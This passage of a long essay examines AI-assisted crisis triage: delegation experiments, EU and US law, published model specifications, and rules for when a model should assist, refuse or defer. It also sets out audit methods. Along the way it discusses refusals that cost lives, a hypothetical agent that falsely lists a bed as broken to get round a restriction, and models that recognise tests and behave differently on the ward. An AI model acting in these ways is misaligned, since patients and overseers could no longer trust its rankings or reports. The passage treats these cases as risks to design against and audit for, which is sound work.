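Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to AI and less willing to delegate to a person. Participants who could delegate to AI also rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the choice was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Among those who could delegate to a person instead, the rating of AI was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech infer that people talk themselves into trusting AI because this lets them pass on a decision they don't want to be responsible for.

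The inference is plausible, but the difference in ratings is small, and even 2.81 is below the middle of the scale. Most people also chose not to delegate. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to AI said it would decide better, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Those answers could be sincere or excuses. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked, which was a neural network trained on the choices of people who had decided for themselves. Both kinds of delegate therefore reflected other participants' judgement.

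A triage officer usually learns what happened to the patient, which may make responsibility harder to avoid. Still, an officer who doesn't want to be responsible for a decision has a reason not to look hard for the program's mistakes. This problem differs from automation bias, and giving the officer more time wouldn't necessarily solve it.

### What European law requires

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage patients in emergency healthcare. Such systems remain legal, as the emergency-number association EENA explains in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, but they have to meet extra requirements.

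Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that allowed its officer one minute per patient would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. The hospital must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person seriously harmed by such a decision ask the hospital to explain the system's role.

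The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For systems listed in Annex III, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for existing systems, so a program that a hospital installs in early 2027 may be exempt for longer. Raposo (2026) criticises the delay in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has postponed the demands without fixing them.

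The Act's definition of AI leaves out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have covered Stanford's formula and may not cover a program that simply adds up SOFA points. But a hospital that turns a general-purpose language model into a triage tool can take on the duties of a provider, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The hospital would then have to do much of the work that the Act normally assigns to the maker.

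### American rules and emergency immunity

In 2024, the US health department issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers both automated and non-automated tools, so it applies to a SOFA table on paper as well as to a learned model. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals that take federal health funding have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

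SOFA doesn't use race as an input, so a hospital could complete that search and miss that the score overestimates Black patients' risk. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply. In October 2025, a federal court struck down gender identity provisions in the same regulations, but not the duty to check decision tools for race, age or disability. That was the position at the end of 2025, but the department can rewrite the rule or choose not to enforce it.

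Other laws protect the people who make rationing decisions. The Network for Public Health Law explains that an emergency declaration, or the activation of crisis standards, may shield them from claims of ordinary negligence. Following a published plan also helps a doctor show that a decision was reasonable. Taking a ventilator away from a patient carries more legal risk than not providing one.

Once the health secretary issues a declaration, the federal PREP Act also limits liability for the use of drugs, devices and other countermeasures against a health threat. The Network thinks this may include giving a countermeasure to one patient instead of another. The Act does not protect wilful misconduct.

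It is unclear whether these shields protect software makers. State laws often protect health workers and hospitals, and a software company is neither. The PREP Act is broader, because it covers people who "supplied technical or scientific advice or assistance" to a programme for distributing countermeasures. A company whose software allocates ventilators in a pandemic could argue that this describes its work. After an earthquake, the company might have no PREP Act declaration to rely on.

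### One wrongful denial

Suppose Ruth is in an American hospital that has activated crisis standards and uses the Pittsburgh SOFA bands. The program mistakenly scores her using another patient's creatinine result of 3.6, which raises her SOFA score from 5 to 8. She now ties with Daniel, who gets the ventilator because he is younger. The officer approves the recommendation after a minute, and Ruth dies.

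Her daughter's best chance was to act before then. Under White and Lo's policy, a family can appeal if the team has miscalculated the score. But a total of 8 wouldn't have looked suspicious, so to find the mistake she would have needed the six separate organ scores and someone who knew that Ruth's kidneys were healthy.

Whoever represents Ruth's estate can request her medical records, which the hospital must normally provide within 30 days. The records should show her creatinine results and may show her priority score, but they won't show Daniel's score, because it is private. The daughter would probably have to sue to get Daniel's score, the program's logs, or the maker's error reports.

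| Possible defendant | What they controlled | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Triage officer | Whether to check the result | Emergency immunity, and only a minute to check |
| Hospital | The choice of program, its link to the laboratory and the officer's workload | Emergency immunity may cover it too |
| Software maker | How the program matches results to patients | It can blame the hospital's data or the officer's approval |
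| State | The scoring rule | Government immunity, and the rule did not cause the mix-up |

The hospital looks most responsible because it controlled the program's data and the time available for review, but it may be well protected from liability. The program's maker may have less immunity, but the daughter would need technical evidence that the software caused the error.

She would also have to show that the mistake caused the death. American courts traditionally ask whether the patient would more likely than not have survived without the error. With the right score, Ruth would have had the ventilator and an 80% chance of survival, so the claim meets that test. If the right score had only put her in a lottery with one other patient, her chance would have been 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and the claim could fail. A claim for a patient like Maya, who had a 40% chance on the ventilator, could fail however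 obvious the mistake was. Some states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival, but in the others, patients with the worst odds have the least legal protection.

The claim would be different if the creatinine reading were really Ruth's and came from stable kidney disease. The program would then have worked as intended, and her daughter would have to challenge the score itself under disability law. If the score were accurate and the family objected only to the hospital's aim, they would probably have no claim against anyone and would have to campaign to change the policy.

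In a European hospital after December 2027, the daughter might get an explanation without going to court, though Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the affected person and doesn't mention relatives. A revised EU directive holds software makers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Stanford's residents got their list changed within days because hundreds of them could compare notes and see that almost none were on it. Ruth's daughter would see only one patient's score, so she would have nothing to compare it with.

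## Specifying and auditing when a model should assist, refuse or defer

Ruth's daughter would have had more information if the hospital had written down, before the disaster, what its program could decide alone and how staff would check it. A program can assist by doing the requested task, refuse, or defer by giving a named person the choice and the information needed to make it. A hospital setting these limits can build on the rules that companies that make language models already publish for how their models should behave.

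### What developers have written so far

OpenAI published a new edition of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to affected people's circumstances and following professional norms, which in a hospital would presumably include its crisis standards.

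A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, the developer of an application gives instructions within them, and the user gives instructions within both. A software company could therefore include a hospital's triage policy in its instructions to the model, and an officer who wanted to favour a colleague couldn't simply tell the model to ignore it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own. So a model that concluded a lottery was better should still apply the SOFA bands if the hospital has adopted them. But according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), under the new edition the model should warn people about a bad decision and flag its disagreement, without replacing their judgement with its own.

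Some of the detail suits triage well. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI doesn't want the model to use information merely because it is available, and wants it to distinguish what a person said from what it has inferred. A model that followed this would ignore a remark about frequent visits unless it bore on survival, and wouldn't treat a guess about Ruth's wishes as a refusal of treatment. The model should also disclose its assumptions or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. In OpenAI's example, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user first if the bank details have changed.

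That answer is uncontroversial. Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. A hard case would be an agent that has a free ventilator and can't reach the triage officer by phone. In the previous edition, OpenAI (2025) named preventing serious harm "to users or others" as one of its goals, but that doesn't help much in a shortage, because someone goes without treatment whether or not the agent makes a recommendation.

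Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* dates the first version to May 2023, when Anthropic drew its principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version is far longer and relies more on judgement. In it, Anthropic writes that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that Claude should point people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever instructions the business using it has given. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. A hospital can more easily check whether a model follows rules, but a model that has only rules may do badly in a case nobody foresaw.

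Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* runs to 37 pages, centres on human control and will guide models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for those models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal reported in September 2026 that a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. That rule is sensible in an office, but in triage a failed task can leave a ventilator idle. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the code binds Microsoft's own models but not those from other companies that Microsoft hosts. A hospital manager might not realise this.

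Usage policies bind the customer rather than the model. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers from automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review healthcare output before anyone relies on it, but since September 2025 this requirement has applied only to consumer-facing products, so it may not cover a tool that only triage officers see. Neither policy specifies what should happen if nobody can reach the reviewer. Neither sets a minimum review time, so an officer who approved one ranking a minute would arguably comply with both.

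A hospital has to decide on the aim, the reviewer's workload and the fallback itself. OpenAI lets anyone reuse the text of the Model Spec, so the hospital can at least copy its format.

### Eight requests

Suppose a hospital or ambulance service has adopted a public triage policy and wants to specify how a language model should respond to different requests. One reasonable specification is below.

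| Request | Response | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help plan for a disaster | Assist | People have time to debate the result and correct it | One model advising hundreds of hospitals could push them all towards the same aim |
| Compute a score from a chart | Assist, showing each component and any missing value | Anyone can recalculate it | It applies a flawed score faster |
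| Check a finished ranking for errors | Assist | A second check can catch a wrong result in time | Officers may stop checking for themselves |
| Rank patients for an authorised triage officer | Assist under the adopted policy, and defer where the policy doesn't decide | The public can know the aim, and the officer can know the patient | A rushed officer will approve anything |
| Advise a lone responder who can't contact anyone | Assist at once with the standard method | Waiting may kill more people than a mistake | The model knows only what the responder types |
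| Rank patients by a barred trait | Refuse that ranking and offer one under the policy | The law or the policy forbids it | A barred trait such as age may predict survival |
| Tell a member of the public who deserves care | Explain the policy and the arguments, but refuse to judge real people's worth | The person may need to understand or appeal a decision | Declining to give a verdict can look evasive |
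| Assign beds directly, as an agent | Defer to a named officer, with a time limit and a fallback | A wrong assignment is hard to undo | Beds stand empty while the officer decides |

The model should refuse only the objectionable part of a request. If an officer asks for a ranking that leaves out patients with dementia, the model should refuse to exclude them but still rank everyone by short-term survival. Refusing the whole request would protect nobody, because the officer would still have to choose. The objection to excluding age is serious, since Hermsen and colleagues found that adding age improved SOFA's predictions. But a model that quietly used age where a state forbids it would be overruling the state on a question the state had the authority to settle. The model could reasonably tell planners, well before a disaster, what harm the ban is likely to do.

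Someone who asks who deserves care may have a practical reason. For example, Ruth's daughter could ask why her mother lost the ventilator. A model could help by telling her to ask for the six separate organ scores and to question the high creatinine result. This doesn't require ranking patients, and it might save Ruth's life if the advice comes early enough.

An agent with access to the bed system needs the tightest limits because it can change the outcome without persuading anyone. Mowshowitz highlights a note in the new Model Spec that a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. Under that rule, an agent barred from giving Daniel the last bed is also barred from holding it for him by falsely listing it as broken until he reaches the front of the queue.

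### What a refusal can cost

A model's refusal to rank victims can lead to more deaths, even though it looks cautious. Suppose a paramedic has no phone signal, one ambulance place every half hour and a model running on a tablet. The victims are the three with gunshot wounds from the Sacco example, where the best order saved about a third of a life more, on average, than sending those with the best odds of survival first. If the model knew the method but refused to help, the paramedic could lose that gain, unless they already had the printed list.

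Telling the paramedic to ask a doctor could do about as much harm. If the ambulance waited half an hour for a reply, the victim with a score of 7 would have a chance of survival 31 percentage points lower.

The model can't confirm that the person typing is a paramedic. An impostor would gain very little, though, because the colour-tag rules and the Sacco scores are public. Asking for proof would delay only people who need the answer quickly.

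Auditors can easily miss the harm caused by a refusal because there is no wrong ranking to find. A hospital should log refusals and unanswered referrals alongside recommendations, and find out what happened to the patients.

### A rule for deferring

Deferring makes sense if a person is likely to improve the decision by more than the wait costs. Let

- E_A be the expected number of avoidable deaths if the program's recommendation takes effect at once
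- E_H be the number if a person reviews the recommendation first
- q be the chance that this person replies in time
- D be the expected number of deaths that the wait itself causes.

If nobody replies, the recommendation takes effect after all. Deferring then costs D + q × E_H + (1 − q) × E_A, and acting at once costs E_A. So the program should defer if

D < q × (E_A − E_H)

Suppose, as in the earlier example of 60 recommendations an hour, that 10% of recommendations are wrong, that proper review catches 70% of the mistakes, and that a one-minute glance catches 10%. Suppose also that each mistake causes 0.3 deaths on average, and that both officers take ten minutes to reply, but the rushed one spends nine of them on other patients. These numbers are invented, except for the harm from the responder's delay, which is the Sacco victim's lost chance of survival.

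| Situation | q | E_A | E_H | Gain from asking | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with time for proper review | 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.005 | Defer |
| Officer with one minute per case | 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.005 | Act at once |
| Lone responder, distant doctor | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.310 | Advise at once |

In the last row, the responder on the scene still makes the decision, and the program only gives advice without waiting for the doctor.

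The officer's workload matters more here than the quality of the program. Asking the rushed officer is worse than not asking, because that officer corrects almost nothing and the patient still waits. Under the rule, if each ten minutes of waiting adds 0.005 deaths, the program can wait about 40 minutes for proper review before the delay causes more deaths than the review prevents.

Whether the model should defer also depends on the fallback when nobody answers. Suppose the hospital allowed no action without approval, so that an unanswered request left the ventilator idle and lowered a patient's chance of survival by 40 percentage points. With a 5% chance that nobody answers, deferring to the careful officer would then lead to 0.005 + 0.95 × 0.009 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.034, expected deaths. That is more than the 0.030 from acting at once. With the fallback, deferring leads to 0.015.

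Counting only deaths leaves out the argument that a person should own the choice. Someone who accepts it can add a value V for each decision that a person makes:

D < q × (E_A − E_H + V)

If V is 0.01, meaning that keeping a human responsible is worth one extra death in every 100 decisions, the program should defer even to the rushed officer. Many people would find it distasteful to put a number on this, even though a hospital that insists on human approval in every case has accepted some extra deaths for the same reason, without knowing how many.

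E_A is the least reliable input, especially for a new disease. A hospital with no outcome data yet should assume that the program is much less accurate than its earlier tests suggested. This favours deferring to the officer, if the officer has better information and isn't relying on the same doubtful score.

### Handing over some decisions but not others

E_A combines two problems, since a program can misjudge who will survive or optimize for something other than the hospital's goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates these problems and adds a third factor, reach, meaning the decisions and options available to the system.

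They prove that it is rational to hand over every possible decision only under a very strict condition. If the person learned exactly what the system believes and values, she would have to come round to its preferences in every case. Few systems will ever meet that condition. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. For any way of deciding, Herrmann and colleagues define a score

S = L − G

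where L is the expected loss from wrong decisions and G is the expected gain from right ones. A person should delegate if the system's score is at or below her own. If both would face the same decisions, comparing L is enough.

Their first example shows that better information may not make up for different priorities. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it because the average is 2. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box, but his payoff is either 4 above hers or 3 below it. Across the twelve cases in the paper's appendix, Alice averages 1.92 if Bob decides and 2 if she does, so she should keep the choice. The margin is much smaller than the published scores suggest, because Bob's published gain leaves out two cases where he rightly opens the box.

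In a hospital, the balance could go the other way. Suppose an officer loses an average of 0.05 lives per decision through mistakes. A program loses 0.03 in ordinary cases but 0.15 in the one case in ten that involves a heavy drinker, because it gives drinkers lower priority than the policy allows.

| Who decides | Avoidable deaths, 90 ordinary cases | Avoidable deaths, 10 cases with a heavy drinker | Total |
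|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Program | 2.7 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Program for ordinary cases, officer for the rest | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

If the hospital judges only by total deaths, it should prefer the program to the officer, even though the program is prejudiced against drinkers. That criterion doesn't account for the fact that drinkers are a tenth of the cases but a third of the program's deaths. A hospital that thinks this is wrong has to adopt a separate rule against it. Splitting the work between the program and the officer avoids the conflict, as long as the hospital has discovered the prejudice and can recognise the cases it affects.

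The options available to an agent can matter as much as its accuracy or values. In another example by Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob think alike, but Bob can also open two boxes that contain only gains. His score of −1.57 is lower than her −0.11, so she should let him choose. Similarly, a medical agent that can see every free bed in the region might find Daniel a ventilator in another city, so that nobody has to choose between him and Ruth. But an agent that can also take ventilators away from patients has more harmful options than the officer had, and the same calculation can then weigh against deferring to it.

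The theory assumes that the system has consistent preferences. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not, and the small models that Pokharel and colleagues tested sometimes preferred patient A to B, B to C, and C to A. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trying it repeatedly, but warn that this works less well when the stakes are high. A hospital therefore has to do most of this learning before a shortage.

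### Turning clauses into tests

A hospital can't assume that a model follows even its own developer's rules. OpenAI writes that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick reports. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated check in which software writes prompts to test particular rules and language models judge the answers. The researchers tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. GPT-4.1, for example, broke a rule about realistic optimism by making unrealistic guarantees.

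A triage policy needs tests whose results people can count, because a language model used as a judge may have the same bias the hospital is looking for.

| Clause in the hospital's policy | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks are right for every group | Compare predicted and observed deaths by group | Errors in small groups, and among patients refused treatment |
| Barred traits don't change the order | Change one trait in a record and run it again | Other details that reveal the trait |
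| The order of the list doesn't matter | Shuffle the list and rank it again | A prejudice that never varies |
| The program saves more people than a lottery | Replay a past surge | New diseases and treatments |
| The program works on this hospital's data | Run it silently beside staff | How staff react to its advice |
| Officers make the decisions | Log the advice, the decision, the time taken and the reason | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
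| Staff can stop the program | Rehearse a written stop rule | Harm that builds up slowly |
| The public can judge the results | Publish them and hold a review | Harm already done |

Even groups much larger than the ten patients with muscular dystrophy in the earlier example can be too small for a calibration test. Suppose a program gives 200 disabled patients a 30% risk of death each. We would expect about 60 deaths, but anything from 48 to 72 is consistent with the prediction. If their true risk were 25%, the program would be giving them too low a priority, yet it would still pass the test about two times in three. With 1,000 patients, it would nearly always fail.

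### What no flips in 300 pairs proves

In a paired test, staff copy a record, change one trait such as race, and check whether the patient's place changes. Suppose they try 300 independent pairs and no place changes. The true rate could still be above zero. If a fraction p of all such pairs would flip, the chance of seeing none in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with a clean result:

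p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Independent pairs, no flips | Highest flip rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% rate would mean 50 altered places in 5,000 rankings. A hospital with that rate shouldn't tell patients that race has no effect, even though the rate may be far lower than a tired doctor's.

The pairs also have to be independent. If staff make ten versions of each of 30 charts, they have 300 pairs, but the ten versions of a chart may all pass or fail together. The 300 pairs could then provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. The result applies only to the model version, prompt and kinds of record that staff tested, so they have to repeat the test after an update.

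Some flips are noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same record. Staff should therefore also run unchanged records twice and count how often the order changes. The direction of the flips also helps distinguish noise from a real effect. If 15 places change when staff add a psychiatric history, and 12 of the changes move the patient down, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 3.5% of the time, which would be a good reason to test more records.

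Shuffling can also show when the program should defer. There are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to list 30 patients, so staff can try only a sample, perhaps 100. If ten ventilators are free and Daniel ranks between sixth and eighth in every version tried, the order of the list doesn't affect whether he gets one. If Maya ranks anywhere from eighth to thirteenth, the order could decide whether she gets one, so an officer should look at her case.

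### Replaying a past surge

Walsh and colleagues built a platform that compares policies written by people, but a hospital could adapt it in four steps to test a program that ranks patients.

1. Each simulated morning, the program receives only what staff knew at that time.
2. It ranks the patients or defers. A simulated officer replies after a set delay, and sometimes not at all.
3. The testers plant mistakes, such as a creatinine result from the wrong patient, and record whether the program notices.
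4. They compare survivors, life-years and results for each group with those of a lottery and of the existing policies.

The second step is worth the extra work because it tests the fallback. A program that ranks patients well may still do badly if it defers 80 cases to one person at nine in the morning.

Repeating the simulation thousands of times averages out chance variation, but all of the platform's patients still came from one city in one spring. The testers would also have to vary the assumed death rate among patients refused a ventilator. A language model's training text probably includes many papers about who died of COVID-19 in 2020, so a good result on that surge may partly reflect knowledge that no doctor had then. Unpublished records of a more recent illness would be a fairer test.

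### Silent running and models that recognise tests

In silent running, for example through a winter flu season, the program ranks current patients but staff don't see the results. Afterwards, a panel could review the cases where the program and the staff disagreed, without knowing which ranking came from which. Silent running can reveal a broken link to the laboratory, which a replay on tidy old records would miss. It can't show how much officers would rely on the rankings, because nobody acts on them.

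Silent running also helps because models can sometimes recognise a test. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell test conversations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83, and today's models are probably better at it. A model that recognises a test might treat two patients alike in the test but differently on the ward. This could happen even if the model isn't scheming, because a chart in which staff have changed only the word for the patient's race may look like the fairness tests in its training data.

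OpenAI's new Model Spec addresses part of this problem. Under the passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like an evaluation. Mowshowitz wonders why the passage covers only side effects and not all effects. The exception also matters for hospitals, because staff who tell an agent that a drill isn't real have given it permission to behave differently. It would be better for staff to disconnect the agent from the live bed system without telling it that it's in a drill.

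During silent running, the model gets the same prompt and the same untidy records as in a real shortage, so little distinguishes the test from real use. Staff can also compare the results with those from paired tests. If the model ranks psychiatric patients slightly below similar patients in silent running but never does so in paired tests, the paired tests may be missing a bias, although the groups could also differ in ways that the records don't show.

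### Override logs, a stop rule and a public review

Once the program is in use, the hospital should record every recommendation, the officer's decision, the time the officer spent on it and the reason for any override. The override rate alone means little, because an officer who never overrides may have an excellent program or may not be reading its recommendations. Planting mistakes in a drill can help distinguish the two. Suppose officers catch four of 20 planted mistakes, or 20%. If they corrected six real mistakes the week before, there were probably about 30 in total. This estimate is rough, because with only 20 cases the true catch rate could be anywhere from 6% to 44%, which puts the total between about 14 and 105. It also assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones. Even so, managers would know that the total was well above six.

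A stop rule sets out in advance when staff must switch the program off. One version compares deaths among treated patients with the program's predictions. If n patients each had a predicted risk p, staff stop when deaths exceed

n × p + 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

For 50 patients with a 30% risk, about 15 deaths are expected, and the program stops if 25 die. The threshold is three standard deviations instead of two because daily checks would otherwise produce frequent false alarms. Patients on ventilators can take weeks to die or recover, so this alarm may come after the worst of the surge. The hospital also needs faster triggers, such as one confirmed case of a result coming from the wrong patient, or an hour in which officers had less than the agreed time per case.

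OpenAI and Microsoft both want their models to accept shutdown, but that doesn't help staff who have no other way to rank patients. The triage officer should be able to stop the program without a manager's approval, and staff should have practised ranking patients on paper. If stopping the program would force them back to first come, first served by telephone, they will hesitate to do it.

The public review should cover the policy as well as the program. For each group, the hospital could publish how many patients needed the resource, how many received it and how many died, along with the number of overrides, refusals and unanswered requests. These counts would let families make some of the comparisons that Stanford's residents could make for themselves. Counts for very small groups, such as two patients with muscular dystrophy, might identify the patients, so an independent reviewer should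 see the full records. Weekly counts could still change who gets a ventilator in the current disaster, whereas a report published a year later can help only in the next one.
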